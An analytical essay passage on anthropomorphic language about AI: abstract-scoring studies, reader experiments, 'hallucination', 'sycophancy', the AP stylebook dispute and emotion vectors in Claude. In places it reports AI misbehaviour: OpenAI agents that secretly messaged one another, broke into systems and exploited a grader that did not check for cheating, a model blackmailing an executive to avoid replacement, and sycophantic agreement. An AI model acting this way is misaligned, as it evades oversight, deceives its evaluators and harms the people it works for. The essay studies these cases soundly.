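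There is some reason to doubt the figure in the text. If it is right, 11 percent of abstracts in computational linguistics were anthropomorphic in 2022 and 34 percent of those in computer science as a whole were in January 2023, even though Cheng and colleagues had found computational linguistics to be the most anthropomorphic of the large categories. A figure within the graph's range would make this gap smaller. Both the text and the graph show that the share rose, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the level.

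### What the score picks up

Because one sentence is enough to flag an abstract, longer abstracts are more likely to be flagged. If every sentence has a 5 percent chance of scoring above zero, an abstract with three sentences has a 14 percent chance of being flagged (1 − 0.95³), and one with six sentences has a 26 percent chance.

Abstracts have been getting longer. *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2018) puts the average at 116 words in 1970 and 180 in 2014. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) reports an increase in that field from nearly seven sentences in 2000 to over eight in 2025. Growth at that pace is too slow to explain much of the rise in flagged abstracts. If an abstract of seven sentences had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, it would need between eight and nine to reach 40 percent, and abstracts would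 have had to grow that much in two years. The ACL rise from 5 to 11 percent would require more than twice as many sentences. The number of sentences that mention a system matters more than total length, but Ibrahim and Cheng don't report it. However, the original score also rose, and longer abstracts don't inflate it because it is an average over sentences.

ChatGPT may have contributed to the increase in 2023 and 2024 by helping to write the abstracts. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million papers and found that 796 of 14,484 common words, including "exhibit" and "establish", became significantly more frequent after 2022, with the largest change in computer science. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, 2026) found that abstracts on AI also shifted towards longer words and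 simpler sentence structures after ChatGPT's release. If a writing tool turns "we found fewer errors" into "the model demonstrates greater accuracy", the anthropomorphism score could go up without any change in how researchers think about models. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it can't explain the rise in the ACL figures, nearly all of which came before ChatGPT.

A more basic problem is that the score has little to do with the verbs most people argue about. Cheng and colleagues checked 14 mental verbs, including "think", "know" and "believe". Only "understand" was significantly more common in high-scoring sentences, while "know", "assume" and "mean" were more common in low-scoring ones. The verbs most typical of high scores in the newer data include "understand" and "hallucinate", but also "achieve", "train" and "prompt". People train and prompt other people, which is presumably why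 RoBERTa predicts a word for a person in the gap. Researchers had little reason to write about prompting models until models could respond usefully to prompts, so some of the increase may reflect what researchers now do with models rather than a greater willingness to describe them as human.

To check the score against human judgement, two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences without seeing the scores. On the 300 sentences picked at random, their agreement was 0.40 at first, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.87 after they discussed their disagreements and relabelled the sentences. Sentences they judged anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average, but the correlation was weak, about 0.24 in the random sample. For example, they had agreed not to count a model that "learns" patterns from data as anthropomorphic, but "learn" is one of the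 verbs most typical of high scores. They also compared scores with the average in each sample, so the check doesn't show how well a cut-off at zero works.

The score also can't distinguish an assertion from a denial. One high-scoring sentence, from a news article, begins "Large language models don't actually think". Warnings against anthropomorphism can therefore be counted as examples of it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) avoids this by having a language model judge each text and instructing it not to flag denials such as "AI does not understand language".

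A high score also doesn't mean that a sentence is false. Another high-scoring example describes an AI system that "was able to defeat human players", and AI systems have done that in many games. The share of abstracts flagged is therefore not the share that make undue claims. Nor is the high rate in interpretability a rate of undue claims, because researchers in that field have more occasion than others to write that a model plans something. RoBERTa would give that sentence the same score whether it was supported by an experiment like the one with the rhyming rabbit or by no evidence.

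### Five assumptions

Ibrahim and Cheng treat the vocabulary as a visible sign of a larger problem. They argue that comparing models with people influences which methods researchers try. They identify five assumptions behind current work, and the table gives one alternative to each.

| Stage | Assumption | Where it has helped | An alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Human-like methods are best for models | Step-by-step written reasoning | Reasoning in the activations, without producing words |
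| Making models safe and helpful | Models should reason about human values | Training on human feedback | Detailed rules for each role, such as teacher or assistant |
| Evaluation | Tests should measure models as they measure people | Existing exams | Tests aimed at the errors that a model's training makes likely |
| Explaining behaviour | Human-like behaviour calls for human-like intentions and judgements | Names for failures, such as "hallucination" | Treating the behaviour as role-play |
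| Use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Chat interfaces | Forms and suggested inputs |

Their argument is most convincing about evaluation. They cite McCoy and colleagues, who set aside the comparison with humans and instead predict a system's mistakes from the problem it was trained to solve. A model that learned to predict text should do better on tasks that are common in its training text than on equally difficult tasks that are rare there. Exams written for people aren't designed to test for this difference, so they can miss it. McCoy and colleagues found errors of this kind even in o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason.

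The training example is more mixed. Hao and colleagues had a model feed its final activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, so that it could work through a problem without words. This challenges the idea that reasoning has to be verbal, but it would also leave a safety monitor with no written reasoning to read. Ibrahim and Cheng also call the usual way of splitting text into tokens human-like, and suggest using bytes, the small units in which computers store characters. But developers typically let software choose the tokens based on which strings are frequent, and people wouldn't intuitively divide "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". In English, a byte usually corresponds to one letter, so using bytes is arguably closer to how people spell.

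The proposal about values moves the difficulty from the model to the people who write its rules. Rules for the role of a teacher have to specify what a good teacher does, so the people writing them must apply human values even if the model never reasons about any. Ibrahim and Cheng also recommend control theory, which engineers use to keep a system's output within set limits. A thermostat can do this because it measures the temperature, but no comparable instrument measures whether advice is good.

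For interfaces, they point out that the prompts that work best are often structured in ways nobody would use in conversation. A form could show users what the system needs, while an empty chat box encourages them to write as they would to a friend. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026), which they cite for less human-like designs, observes that Claude's interface uses the smallest type on the screen to tell users that Claude is an AI and can make mistakes.

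### "Hallucination"

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), researchers borrowed the word because made-up text, like a hallucination, is hard to tell from the real thing. The survey's standard definition is generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

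Ibrahim and Cheng object that the word "hallucination" hides the mechanism, and that readers apply it to outputs they don't find useful, whether or not these are correct. The second objection doesn't fit the standard definition. If a model summarises an article about Loughborough and adds a cathedral that the article never mentions, the summary is unfaithful even if somebody finds it useful. The objection also conflicts with the opening of their own paper, which describes a hallucination as a factually incorrect answer given with seeming confidence. They are right that invention can be valuable, since Sui and colleagues, whom they cite, found that hallucinated text tends to be richer in narrative, which may suit a novelist. Sui and colleagues prefer to call it "confabulation", but that is also a clinical term for something people do.

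A better complaint about the word "hallucination" is that researchers use it for different things. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for definitions and found no consistency. Suppose a model summarizes an article about Loughborough that doesn't mention the town's university, and adds the university from what it learned in training. The summary is true but unfaithful to its source, so it is a hallucination under some definitions and not under others.

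Inconsistent use of the word "hallucination" could well affect research. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that only 35 percent of recent papers with "hallucination" in the title define it as a confident or plausible error, rather than an answer in which the model expresses uncertainty. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they did so in their own work. A detector that looks for signs of uncertainty will miss mistakes that a model makes confidently, which are the ones most likely to deceive users.

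It is less clear that the word's human origin is to blame. "Error" would need defining just as carefully, since researchers would still have to choose between errors about the source and errors about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) keeps the word and tries to fix the problem by defining it as inaccurate modelling of the world that shows in the output. Some critics think the word is wrong however it is defined. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) recounts their argument that a model is indifferent to the truth rather than misperceiving it, though "indifferent" also describes a human attitude.

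Widespread use of the word "hallucination" has not kept researchers from looking for mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues traced some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's invented answers to features that respond to familiar names, which is the sort of explanation Ibrahim and Cheng want.

### "Sycophancy"

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users or flatters them too much. Ibrahim and Cheng point out that "too much" is a judgement about what the user is trying to achieve. They add that using a human word for this behaviour may encourage researchers to try remedies meant for people, such as prompts that tell the model to be independent. They don't compare the effectiveness of these remedies with that of others.

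In simple cases, researchers can measure the behaviour without guessing at motives. They could ask a model whether the Ajay River lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, then ask again, adding that the user is sure it does. If the answer changes to match, the model has deferred to the user. Young's hint about the Stanford professor was a similar test with a different authority. Judgement is harder to avoid when someone asks whether they were right to leave a job, because there may be no correct answer to compare with. Renaming the behaviour "excessive agreement" would still require that judgement.

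The word "sycophancy" implies a motive, because a sycophant flatters people to gain something. Taken literally, that goes beyond the evidence about models. But the word also suggests a plausible cause, which is that the people whose judgements are used to train a model may well prefer answers that agree with them. Someone who thought about how rewards turn employees into flatterers would have reason to examine those judgements, so in this case the human comparison could lead researchers to consider more remedies.

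Ibrahim and Cheng's alternative comes from linguistics. In conversation, people usually go along with what the other speaker takes for granted, which linguists call accommodation. Cheng and two colleagues have used this to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. This explanation usefully connects sycophancy to failures that don't look like flattery. But people accommodate too, so the improvement came from a more precise comparison with humans.

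Ibrahim and Cheng still describe models as sycophantic in their other work. Ibrahim co-wrote a 2025 study whose title reports that training models to be warm and empathetic makes them "less reliable and more sycophantic", and both worked on a benchmark for what they call social sycophancy.

### Do the words come first?

Ibrahim and Cheng show that alternatives to human-like methods exist and that some work. They don't show that describing models in human terms kept researchers from finding these alternatives, which came largely from researchers in the same field. Researchers might have found more of them, or found them sooner, if they had described models differently, but a list of examples can't establish that. Ibrahim and Cheng write in their abstract that human-like assumptions "may inadvertently constrain" the development of language models, and later write more firmly about how anthropomorphism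 limits the questions researchers ask. Freire and colleagues keep the "may" when they repeat the claim, and the evidence doesn't support anything stronger.

The research may also influence the language. Cheng and colleagues found that scores in the ACL Anthology rose around the arrival of major new systems and methods, from early neural networks for language to the first large language models. Researchers may have started to describe models in more human terms because the models could do more of what only people could do before.

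Human comparisons have also produced some of the field's most useful methods. Ibrahim and Cheng credit them with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and with prompts that ask it to reason step by step. They don't propose to eliminate anthropomorphism, but want researchers to use approaches that don't rely on it as well. Cheng and colleagues describe the field as caught in a "double bind", because human metaphors mislead people about models, yet models often perform better when users address them in human terms, as in "Think step-by-step". That is not very surprising, since the models learned from human writing, and it makes a comparison with people a reasonable first guess about what will work.

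An experiment could test whether the choice of words narrows the range of remedies people consider. Researchers could describe the same failure to one group as "sycophancy" and to another as "changing an answer to match the user's stated view", then compare the remedies each group proposed. If the second group proposed a wider range, that would be direct evidence for Ibrahim and Cheng's claim.

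## Does the wording change what readers believe, and should reporters avoid it?

Several teams have tested how mental verbs affect ordinary readers, but nobody seems to have tested whether the verbs change what researchers do. Critics usually assume that people who read that a system "understands" will expect more of it, and trust it more, than people who read that it "processes".

### Sixteen invented products

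Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, made up sixteen AI products and wrote two short pitches for each. In one pitch, a restaurant app called re-Commender "understands your dining preferences" and "remembers" past ratings. In the other, it "creates a model of your dining inclinations" and "stores" the ratings. Participants chose between paired products, such as the restaurant app and an app that picks stocks, with one product described in the more human wording and the other in the plainer wording. The wordings were assigned at random, so if wording made no difference, participants would choose the product with the more human wording about half the time.

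The researchers asked 640 of the 954 participants which product they would be more likely to trust. These people chose the version described in human terms 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51 percent. The other 314 participants and about half of the 640 were asked which product would give its users better output, and they chose that version 50.9 percent of the time. Neither figure differs significantly from half. If the choices were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points, so the wording had at most a small effect overall. Emily Bender, one of the researchers, has long argued against such language, which makes it less likely that the team was hoping to find no effect.

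The design may have hidden some of the effect, though. In the first round, 258 of 320 people preferred one shopping app to the other. Anyone with a strong preference will pick the same product however the pitches are worded, so the experiment could detect an effect only among people who were close to undecided. Each plainer pitch also removed only one kind of human language. The one for a self-driving truck kept the phrase "never gets tired or distracted".

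The results varied between products. For two personal assistants, one for email and one for household finances, people chose the human wording about 56 percent of the time in both rounds. For two drones, only 43 percent chose it in the first round, and there was no clear preference in the second. Of the 32 tests on individual pairs, five looked significant, when one or two would be expected to by chance. Wording may well matter more for some products than for others, but this is weak evidence about which ones.

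Some participants misunderstood the plainer pitches. One pitch described the email assistant as using "automatic pattern matching" instead of "artificial intelligence", and a participant wrote that they would trust it with their data "more than any AI". Another trusted a legal tool because it "doesn't use neural networks", though the researchers had only renamed them "weighted networks". Here the replacements left readers with false beliefs, as critics say mental verbs can. Two of the researchers still think replacements are worth the effort, and *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) offers some.

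### Eight pages and a warning

An 80-word pitch gives readers little exposure to the wording. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* used longer texts. In that study, 718 people in the United States read seven or eight pages of material from news articles, press releases and white papers, about either language models or recommendation systems. The researchers edited each text into two versions. One version states that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other refers to "the mechanisms behind them".

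Participants answered questions before and after reading, which gave thirteen measures of opinion. They covered whether people might lose control of AI, whether it would match human doctors and teachers, and who is responsible when, for example, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. To compare the two versions, the researchers calculated Bayes factors:

BF = P(results | the wording matters) / P(results | the wording makes no difference)

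A Bayes factor of 10 means the results are ten times as probable if the wording matters as if it doesn't, and 0.1 means the reverse. A low Bayes factor can therefore count as evidence that there is no effect, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find one. With both technologies combined, twelve of the thirteen measures favoured no effect and the other was inconclusive. For language models alone, seven favoured no effect, five were inconclusive, and one, about how AI will compare with human teachers, gave weak evidence of an effect.

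To check whether a reading session of about 40 minutes could change opinions, the researchers gave a separate group of 97 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI. This group's opinion of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative (Bayes factor above 147,000). Their confidence in safety testing also fell, though some of the drop could be because the questions about it differed before and after reading. So a single session can change opinions, and the articles' content mattered more than whether they used words like "think".

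However, the researchers didn't ask participants whether language models think or understand. A reader could finish the article convinced that ChatGPT thinks about its answers and still have the same views about doctors and teachers. The researchers also acknowledge that the study can't show how years of headlines might affect readers.

Chen, Dharmasiri and Kim (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, showed 470 people either no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly than the others that models have mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. A second experiment with 604 people had the same result, but the effects on how much people relied on a model's factual answers were less straightforward. The experiments show that a few minutes of information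 can change what people believe about a model's mind. They don't isolate the effect of a verb such as "thinks", because people who see a model presented as a companion also learn what it is for.

### Descriptions of chatbots and chatbots that say "I"

These experiments tested the effects of what people read or hear about a system. A chatbot that has a name, says "I" and apologises for its mistakes could affect people differently. Inie and colleagues call human-like wording about a system "anthropomorphization by description" and human-like features in the system itself "anthropomorphization by design". Freire and colleagues also separate human-like design from how people interpret a system, since users can see a mind in a program that nobody designed to seem human.

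People sometimes cite evidence about how a machine's design affects its users as though it showed how descriptions of machines affect readers. For example, Inie and colleagues mention a study in which children aged seven to nine tended to repeat the answers of a group of robots that all gave the same wrong answer to a simple visual task. Those children were in a room with the robots, so the result is little evidence of how readers respond when a newspaper writes "the robot thinks".

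The design of chatbots might also explain why descriptions of them have so little effect. Someone who has spent months talking to a chatbot that says "I think" already has an impression of it, and one more "thinks" in an article may not change that. If so, the chatbot's own wording influences readers more than the article's does, and a rule for reporters wouldn't change how chatbots talk.

### "The model decided"

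Describing a system as if it thinks might lead readers to blame the wrong party when it fails, even if they trust it no more than before. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that a phrase like "AI makes a decision" blurs the difference between a system's output and somebody's decision to use it. People select the training data, set the goals and thresholds, and choose where to use the system. If a newspaper reports that a model decided to refuse someone a loan, readers may not think to ask which bank set the cut-off.

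Brookings, a Washington think tank, is mostly concerned with the wording of laws. It wants statutes to use "decide" only for people and institutions, and to name the contractor that runs a face-matching program instead of saying that "AI verifies identity". This is good advice whatever its effect on readers, because a court may need to work out from the text who had a duty to do what.

The advice is harder to apply to news, because whether a sentence names the company doesn't depend on whether it uses a mental verb. "The system gave the application a low score" avoids mental verbs but doesn't mention the bank, while "OpenAI's agents decided to break in" uses one and names the company. A reporter who wants readers to know who was responsible has to name them.

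Brookings doesn't cite a measurement of whether such wording changes whom people blame, but there is some reason to expect that it does. In an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky, readers blamed a Mrs Smith more, and held her liable for more money, when they read that she "toppled the candle" than when they read that "the candle toppled". In an experiment for *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), people gave an AI system more of the responsibility for a picture when the researchers described the system as an artist rather than as a human artist's tool.

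*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) tests the accountability argument most directly. In the study, 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", and the company appears as the model's creator. The students then rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

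| Average rating | AI as agent | AI as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| Dr. A.I. | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The company's rating is slightly higher in the agent column, but it should be lower if agent wording protected companies. Petersen and Almor point out that averages are a poor guide here because many students chose 0, 50 or 100, but the company's medians are almost identical too, at 72 and 71.

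The paper nevertheless concludes that all the students blamed the company less when they read the agent version. This comes from a statistical model in which the effect of the wording could vary with a student's experience of AI. In such a model, the figure for wording alone normally describes only people at the zero point of the experience scale, so it can't support a conclusion about all the students. The model does suggest that the effect of the wording depended on experience, since students with little experience blamed Dr. A.I. more when they read the agent version, while those with more experience didn't.

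The two versions also differ in more than grammar, since only the agent version calls the advice an "error". Both end with families preparing to sue the company, which reminds readers that they could hold it responsible. In the larger experiment with edited articles, participants ranked the user, the company and the AI by responsibility for various harms. The combined results favoured no effect of wording on any of the three rankings.

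Researchers have measured whether wording that presents a model as an agent shifts blame away from companies, and the evidence that it does is weak. The legal danger may also be smaller than the argument suggests. Petersen and Almor mention that companies have already tried to deny legal responsibility for what their AI systems tell people. Air Canada lost when it tried this over its chatbot.

### "Giddy with excitement"

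In the summer of 2026, the argument over wording moved from journals to social media. AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing had secretly exchanged messages and broken into computer systems, including Hugging Face's. On 29 August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set out to explain this in plain English in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026). He wrote that "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" had risen and fallen at OpenAI, and compared one agent to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great. When other agents found the first agent's message, he wrote, they "became giddy with excitement".

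Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness, called Dwarkesh Patel's account "dangerously misleading". *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the core of his objection. According to Seth, the agents don't experience time or anything else, and they don't feel, assume, think, want or figure things out. He said the wording matters because it distracts from OpenAI's lax precautions, could lead readers to misunderstand why the agents did what they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

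Seth's point about excitement is well founded. Patel's evidence for it is what the agents wrote, such as "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and a model could have picked up that phrasing from human writing. "The agents wrote excited messages" would have been accurate and almost as vivid.

Seth is less convincing when he also objects to "discovered" and "figure out". An agent that tries something, finds that it works and then relies on it has discovered something, in a sense that doesn't require feelings. Seth would rather say that agents do "what their code tells them to do", as water runs down a slope. But nobody programmed these agents to swap messages. Their behaviour came from weights set in training, and by Patel's account they broke the rules of the test they were taking. Readers who took Seth literally would think a programmer had ordered the behaviour, which is the sort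 of misunderstanding he wants to prevent.

Patel also holds OpenAI responsible. He calls AI training "kinda sloppy" and writes that the company sometimes accidentally gave its models impossible tasks. He explains that its grader didn't check for cheating and that training rewarded the agents for using the message board. Readers may still remember the reference to Alexander the Great better than the explanation of the grader, but that would need testing.

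*How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) collected other reactions. Sriram Krishnan, who has advised the White House on AI, recommended Patel's timeline but objected that the agents are not civilizations and have no desires. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, had made a related objection the day before Patel's article appeared, in response to a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. She wanted safety researchers to stop using loaded words like "self-sacrificing" and "suicide" for what happens when agents shut down. Besides describing an agent that stops running while others benefit, those words imply that it had a life to lose and chose to give it up.

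Matthew Kenney had written that describing models in human terms shifts blame from the company to "some abstract entity". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, replied that models often do act in human-like ways, so there are "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism". He argued that people who think of these systems only as tools will imagine them as more passive and less clever than they are. This is the argument from prediction again, and it supports expecting human-like behaviour from agents but not using the word "giddy".

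People at the same company take different sides in the dispute. Kasirzadeh and Shevlin disagree, though both work for Google DeepMind. At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, insisted that the technology is a tool, while a researcher known online as roon recommended picturing "guys living in computers". These examples count against the writer Jon Stokes's suggestion that the dispute was between companies, with Google's staff treating AI as a normal technology and Anthropic's staff humanising it. Hurley concludes that nothing predicts which side people will take, though she makes a partial exception for Anthropic, where researchers seem to agree more. A few posts are too little evidence to rule out any influence from employers.

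### The Associated Press takes a position

On 23 September, the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, posted on X: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." It told journalists to avoid language that gives these systems human characteristics. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the post and several angry replies.

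AP had already announced much the same rule when it first added guidance on AI to its stylebook. Meir, in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, adds that reporters should avoid gendered pronouns for AI and remember that the people who build it have their own biases and aims. AP's stated reason, in the entry reproduced in AP Stylebook's *AI*, is that these systems "do not have thoughts or feelings" but can give the impression that they do. AP has therefore combined advice about wording with a claim about what AI is, and people who reject the claim tend to reject the advice too.

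Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, replied that AIs "clearly think and understand", and that any definition of thinking is flawed if it excludes systems that can solve Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems. This is the argument from achievement. Solving such problems is good evidence of ability, but it doesn't show how a system reached its answer.

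Shevlin noted that an AP film review described Optimus Prime, a robot in the *Transformers* films, as mourning and loving. He argued that people often use mental language "without literal commitment", and that a style guide should distinguish between using a word and believing it literally applies. His general point is right, since readers don't suppose that a market has feelings when they read that it "fears" inflation. But the film is a poor comparison, because readers know that Optimus Prime is fictional, and within the story he really does mourn. People disagree about whether ChatGPT thinks, so when a reporter writes that it does, readers can't be sure the word is meant loosely.

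Others defended AP. In October, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* compared the agents to a child who had worked out that a hotel's Wi-Fi password was a guest's surname and room number. Nobody would say that the child had "escaped containment". The comparison mocks dramatic headlines quite effectively, but it is an odd defence of the claim that AI doesn't think, because the child was obviously thinking when working out the password.

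In a *New York Times* opinion piece, *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human*, Weatherby (2026) accepts some anthropomorphism. He says his dog loves him, and he might call a chatbot "you" without believing it is alive. But he objects when AI researchers describe models almost as characters with souls. Anthropic's researchers, for example, had likened models that learn to cheat to Edmund in *King Lear*, who becomes more wicked because others brand him as base. Weatherby believes this way of thinking is behind the current panic about AI and is spreading into headlines and policy. Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, similarly argues that human terms in news reports can exaggerate the threats from AI.

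The experiments so far don't support the idea that wording is what frightens readers. Articles about catastrophe worsened people's opinion of AI, while adding or removing human language in neutral articles made no clear difference. Weatherby may still be right about researchers and officials, since nobody has tested them. But experiments can show whether a model that learns to cheat at one task behaves worse at others, and leaving out Edmund would not make the answer less worrying.

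AP's claim is the weaker part of its statement because it treats "think", "feel", "want" and "understand" as though the evidence were the same for all four. "Feel" concerns experience, which few experts attribute to current models. "Think" and "understand" can also refer to how a system handles information, and whether models do either in that sense depends on the definition and the model. AP says that no AI system does any of the four, without giving a definition. Its definition of anthropomorphizing is also too broad. It includes ascribing human "behaviors" to things that aren't human, which would rule out writing that a program translated a letter. AP doesn't follow such a rule itself. According to Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, the edition published in May describes AI agents as systems designed to act autonomously for a person or institution.

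The advice to avoid saying that a model "thinks" is stronger than the claim that the wording changes what readers believe, and doesn't depend on it. Careful reporters already avoid stating what is in other people's minds. They write that a minister said she was sorry, because they heard her say it and can't check whether she was. They can treat a chatbot the same way without taking a position on whether it has a mind. Columbia Journalism Review also quotes AP's advice to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. An article that does this will usually tell readers more than one that only replaces "thinks" with "processes".

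But applying the rule to every mental word would remove some accurate reporting. If researchers have shown that a model represents a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it, "the model planned the rhyme" is a fair summary of the experiment, and a reporter can add a sentence on how the researchers know. No comparable experiment supports "giddy", so a reporter should quote the message instead.

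## What could be said instead, and what is lost?

A reporter who follows the Associated Press and stops writing "thinks" needs another way to describe what the model does. Some writers replace the word, some qualify it, some apply it to a character instead of the model, and some describe the computation. Each choice leaves out something a reader might need.

### "Undesirable output"

The most systematic set of replacements comes from Inie, Zukerman and Bender's *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"* (2026), which examines scientific texts, news articles and company blogs. According to Glessmer's *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*, the paper sorts human-like wording into eight categories. Two concern cognition: words that present a system as a thinker ("believing") and words for what a thinker has ("skills"). The others cover emotion ("struggling"), communication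 ("answering"), agency ("helping"), human roles ("tutor"), names and pronouns, and biological metaphors ("consuming information"). In June 2026, Bender and Inie published a list of substitutes for everyday use.

Some of the substitutes are improvements. "Image labeling" describes the software's output, which "image recognition" doesn't. "Students used ChatGPT" is better than "ChatGPT assisted students" if nobody checked whether it helped them. The list has no substitute for "struggles", but a number can often replace it. "Mistral struggles with questions about English wards" could become "Mistral got 51 percent of yes-or-no questions about English wards right, where guessing would get 50".

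Other swaps change the meaning. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, recommend saying what a model is "good for" rather than what it is "good at", because "good at" suggests that the model has skills. That works for a transcription program, but not for an ability that nobody wanted. OpenAI's agents were good at breaking into computer systems. People who run such systems need to know that, but few of them would describe the agents as "good for" breaking in.

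The list's replacement for "hallucination" is "undesirable output". Rude replies, irrelevant replies and replies in the wrong language are also undesirable, so the term doesn't single out invented facts. Bender and Inie argue that there is no fundamental difference between desirable and undesirable outputs within the system, only for the people who interpret them. The same kind of computation does produce both, but researchers can sometimes find out what went wrong inside the model, as they did with Haiku's "known answer" features. "False statement" or "statement that the source doesn't support" would name the problem without referring to perception.

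"Success condition", their substitute for "goal", merges what developers set with what a system pursues. The Manhattan taxi network's success condition was predicting the next step of a ride. The destination it steered towards was a goal in a modest sense, but not the success condition. The difference matters more for OpenAI's agents. By Patel's account, the grader didn't check for cheating, so an agent could meet the success condition without doing what the developers wanted. Anyone explaining this needs separate words for what the developers wanted, what the grader rewarded and what the agent was steering towards.

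A few substitutes are as loaded as the words they replace. Bender and Inie suggest "conversation simulator" for "chatbot". A flight simulator doesn't take anyone anywhere, but a chatbot can give someone what a real conversation would, such as the capital of Texas. For "AI agent", they suggest "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly because they like its unpleasant acronym, though they are open to other ideas. "Unverified" would be false of any agent that someone had verified. McDermott's objection to program labels that assume success applies equally to labels that assume failure.

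They admit that their phrases can be long and clunky, but think that's fine if it makes people stop to consider the technology. They also expect odd phrases to become normal with use. Until then, the phrases can mislead. In Inie's own experiment, a participant took "automatic pattern matching" to mean that a product wasn't AI.

They recommend no substitutes for emotion words, because in their view computers have no emotional states to describe. Researchers at Anthropic found something in this area that they wanted to describe, and they kept the word "emotion" and qualified it.

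### "Functional emotions"

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They drew up a list of 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. Then they ran the stories back through the model and computed, for each emotion e,

v(e) = average activations for stories about e − average activations across all the emotions

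The researchers removed the patterns that were also prominent in neutral text and called the result an emotion vector. To check that the vectors respond to more than emotional words, they gave the model a message from someone who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and varied only the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the reply, and the "calm" vector became less active.

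They also tested whether the vectors affect what the model does. The model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, an option rated d points above another wins with probability

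1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a rise of 212 points turns an even choice into one that the model makes about 77 percent of the time. In another test, the model learned that it was about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22 percent of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding "calm" lowered it.

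Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. They define the term in the abstract and say there that functional emotions don't imply any subjective experience, so people who read no further will still see the qualification. In the title they are more cautious still and mention only emotion concepts.

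The wording is less careful outside the paper. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, the announcement for general readers, repeats the definition and says that the results don't tell us whether models feel anything. It defends calling a model "desperate" by saying that the word refers to a measurable pattern of activity with demonstrable effects. But it then asks what follows if functional emotions are part of how models "think and act", and gives no similar defense of "think". The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* puts "emotions" in quotation marks in the headline, but its picture caption begins "Functional feelings", even though the researchers said they had not shown that models have feelings.

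MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Identifies 'Emotional Vectors' Inside Claude That Can Influence AI Behavior* describes the paper as being about how AI systems "internally represent and simulate 171 different human-like emotions". This makes 171 sound like a discovery, a mistake that no qualifier in front of "emotion" would have prevented. The number is the length of the list of words that the researchers drew up, and the same averaging would have produced more vectors from a longer list.

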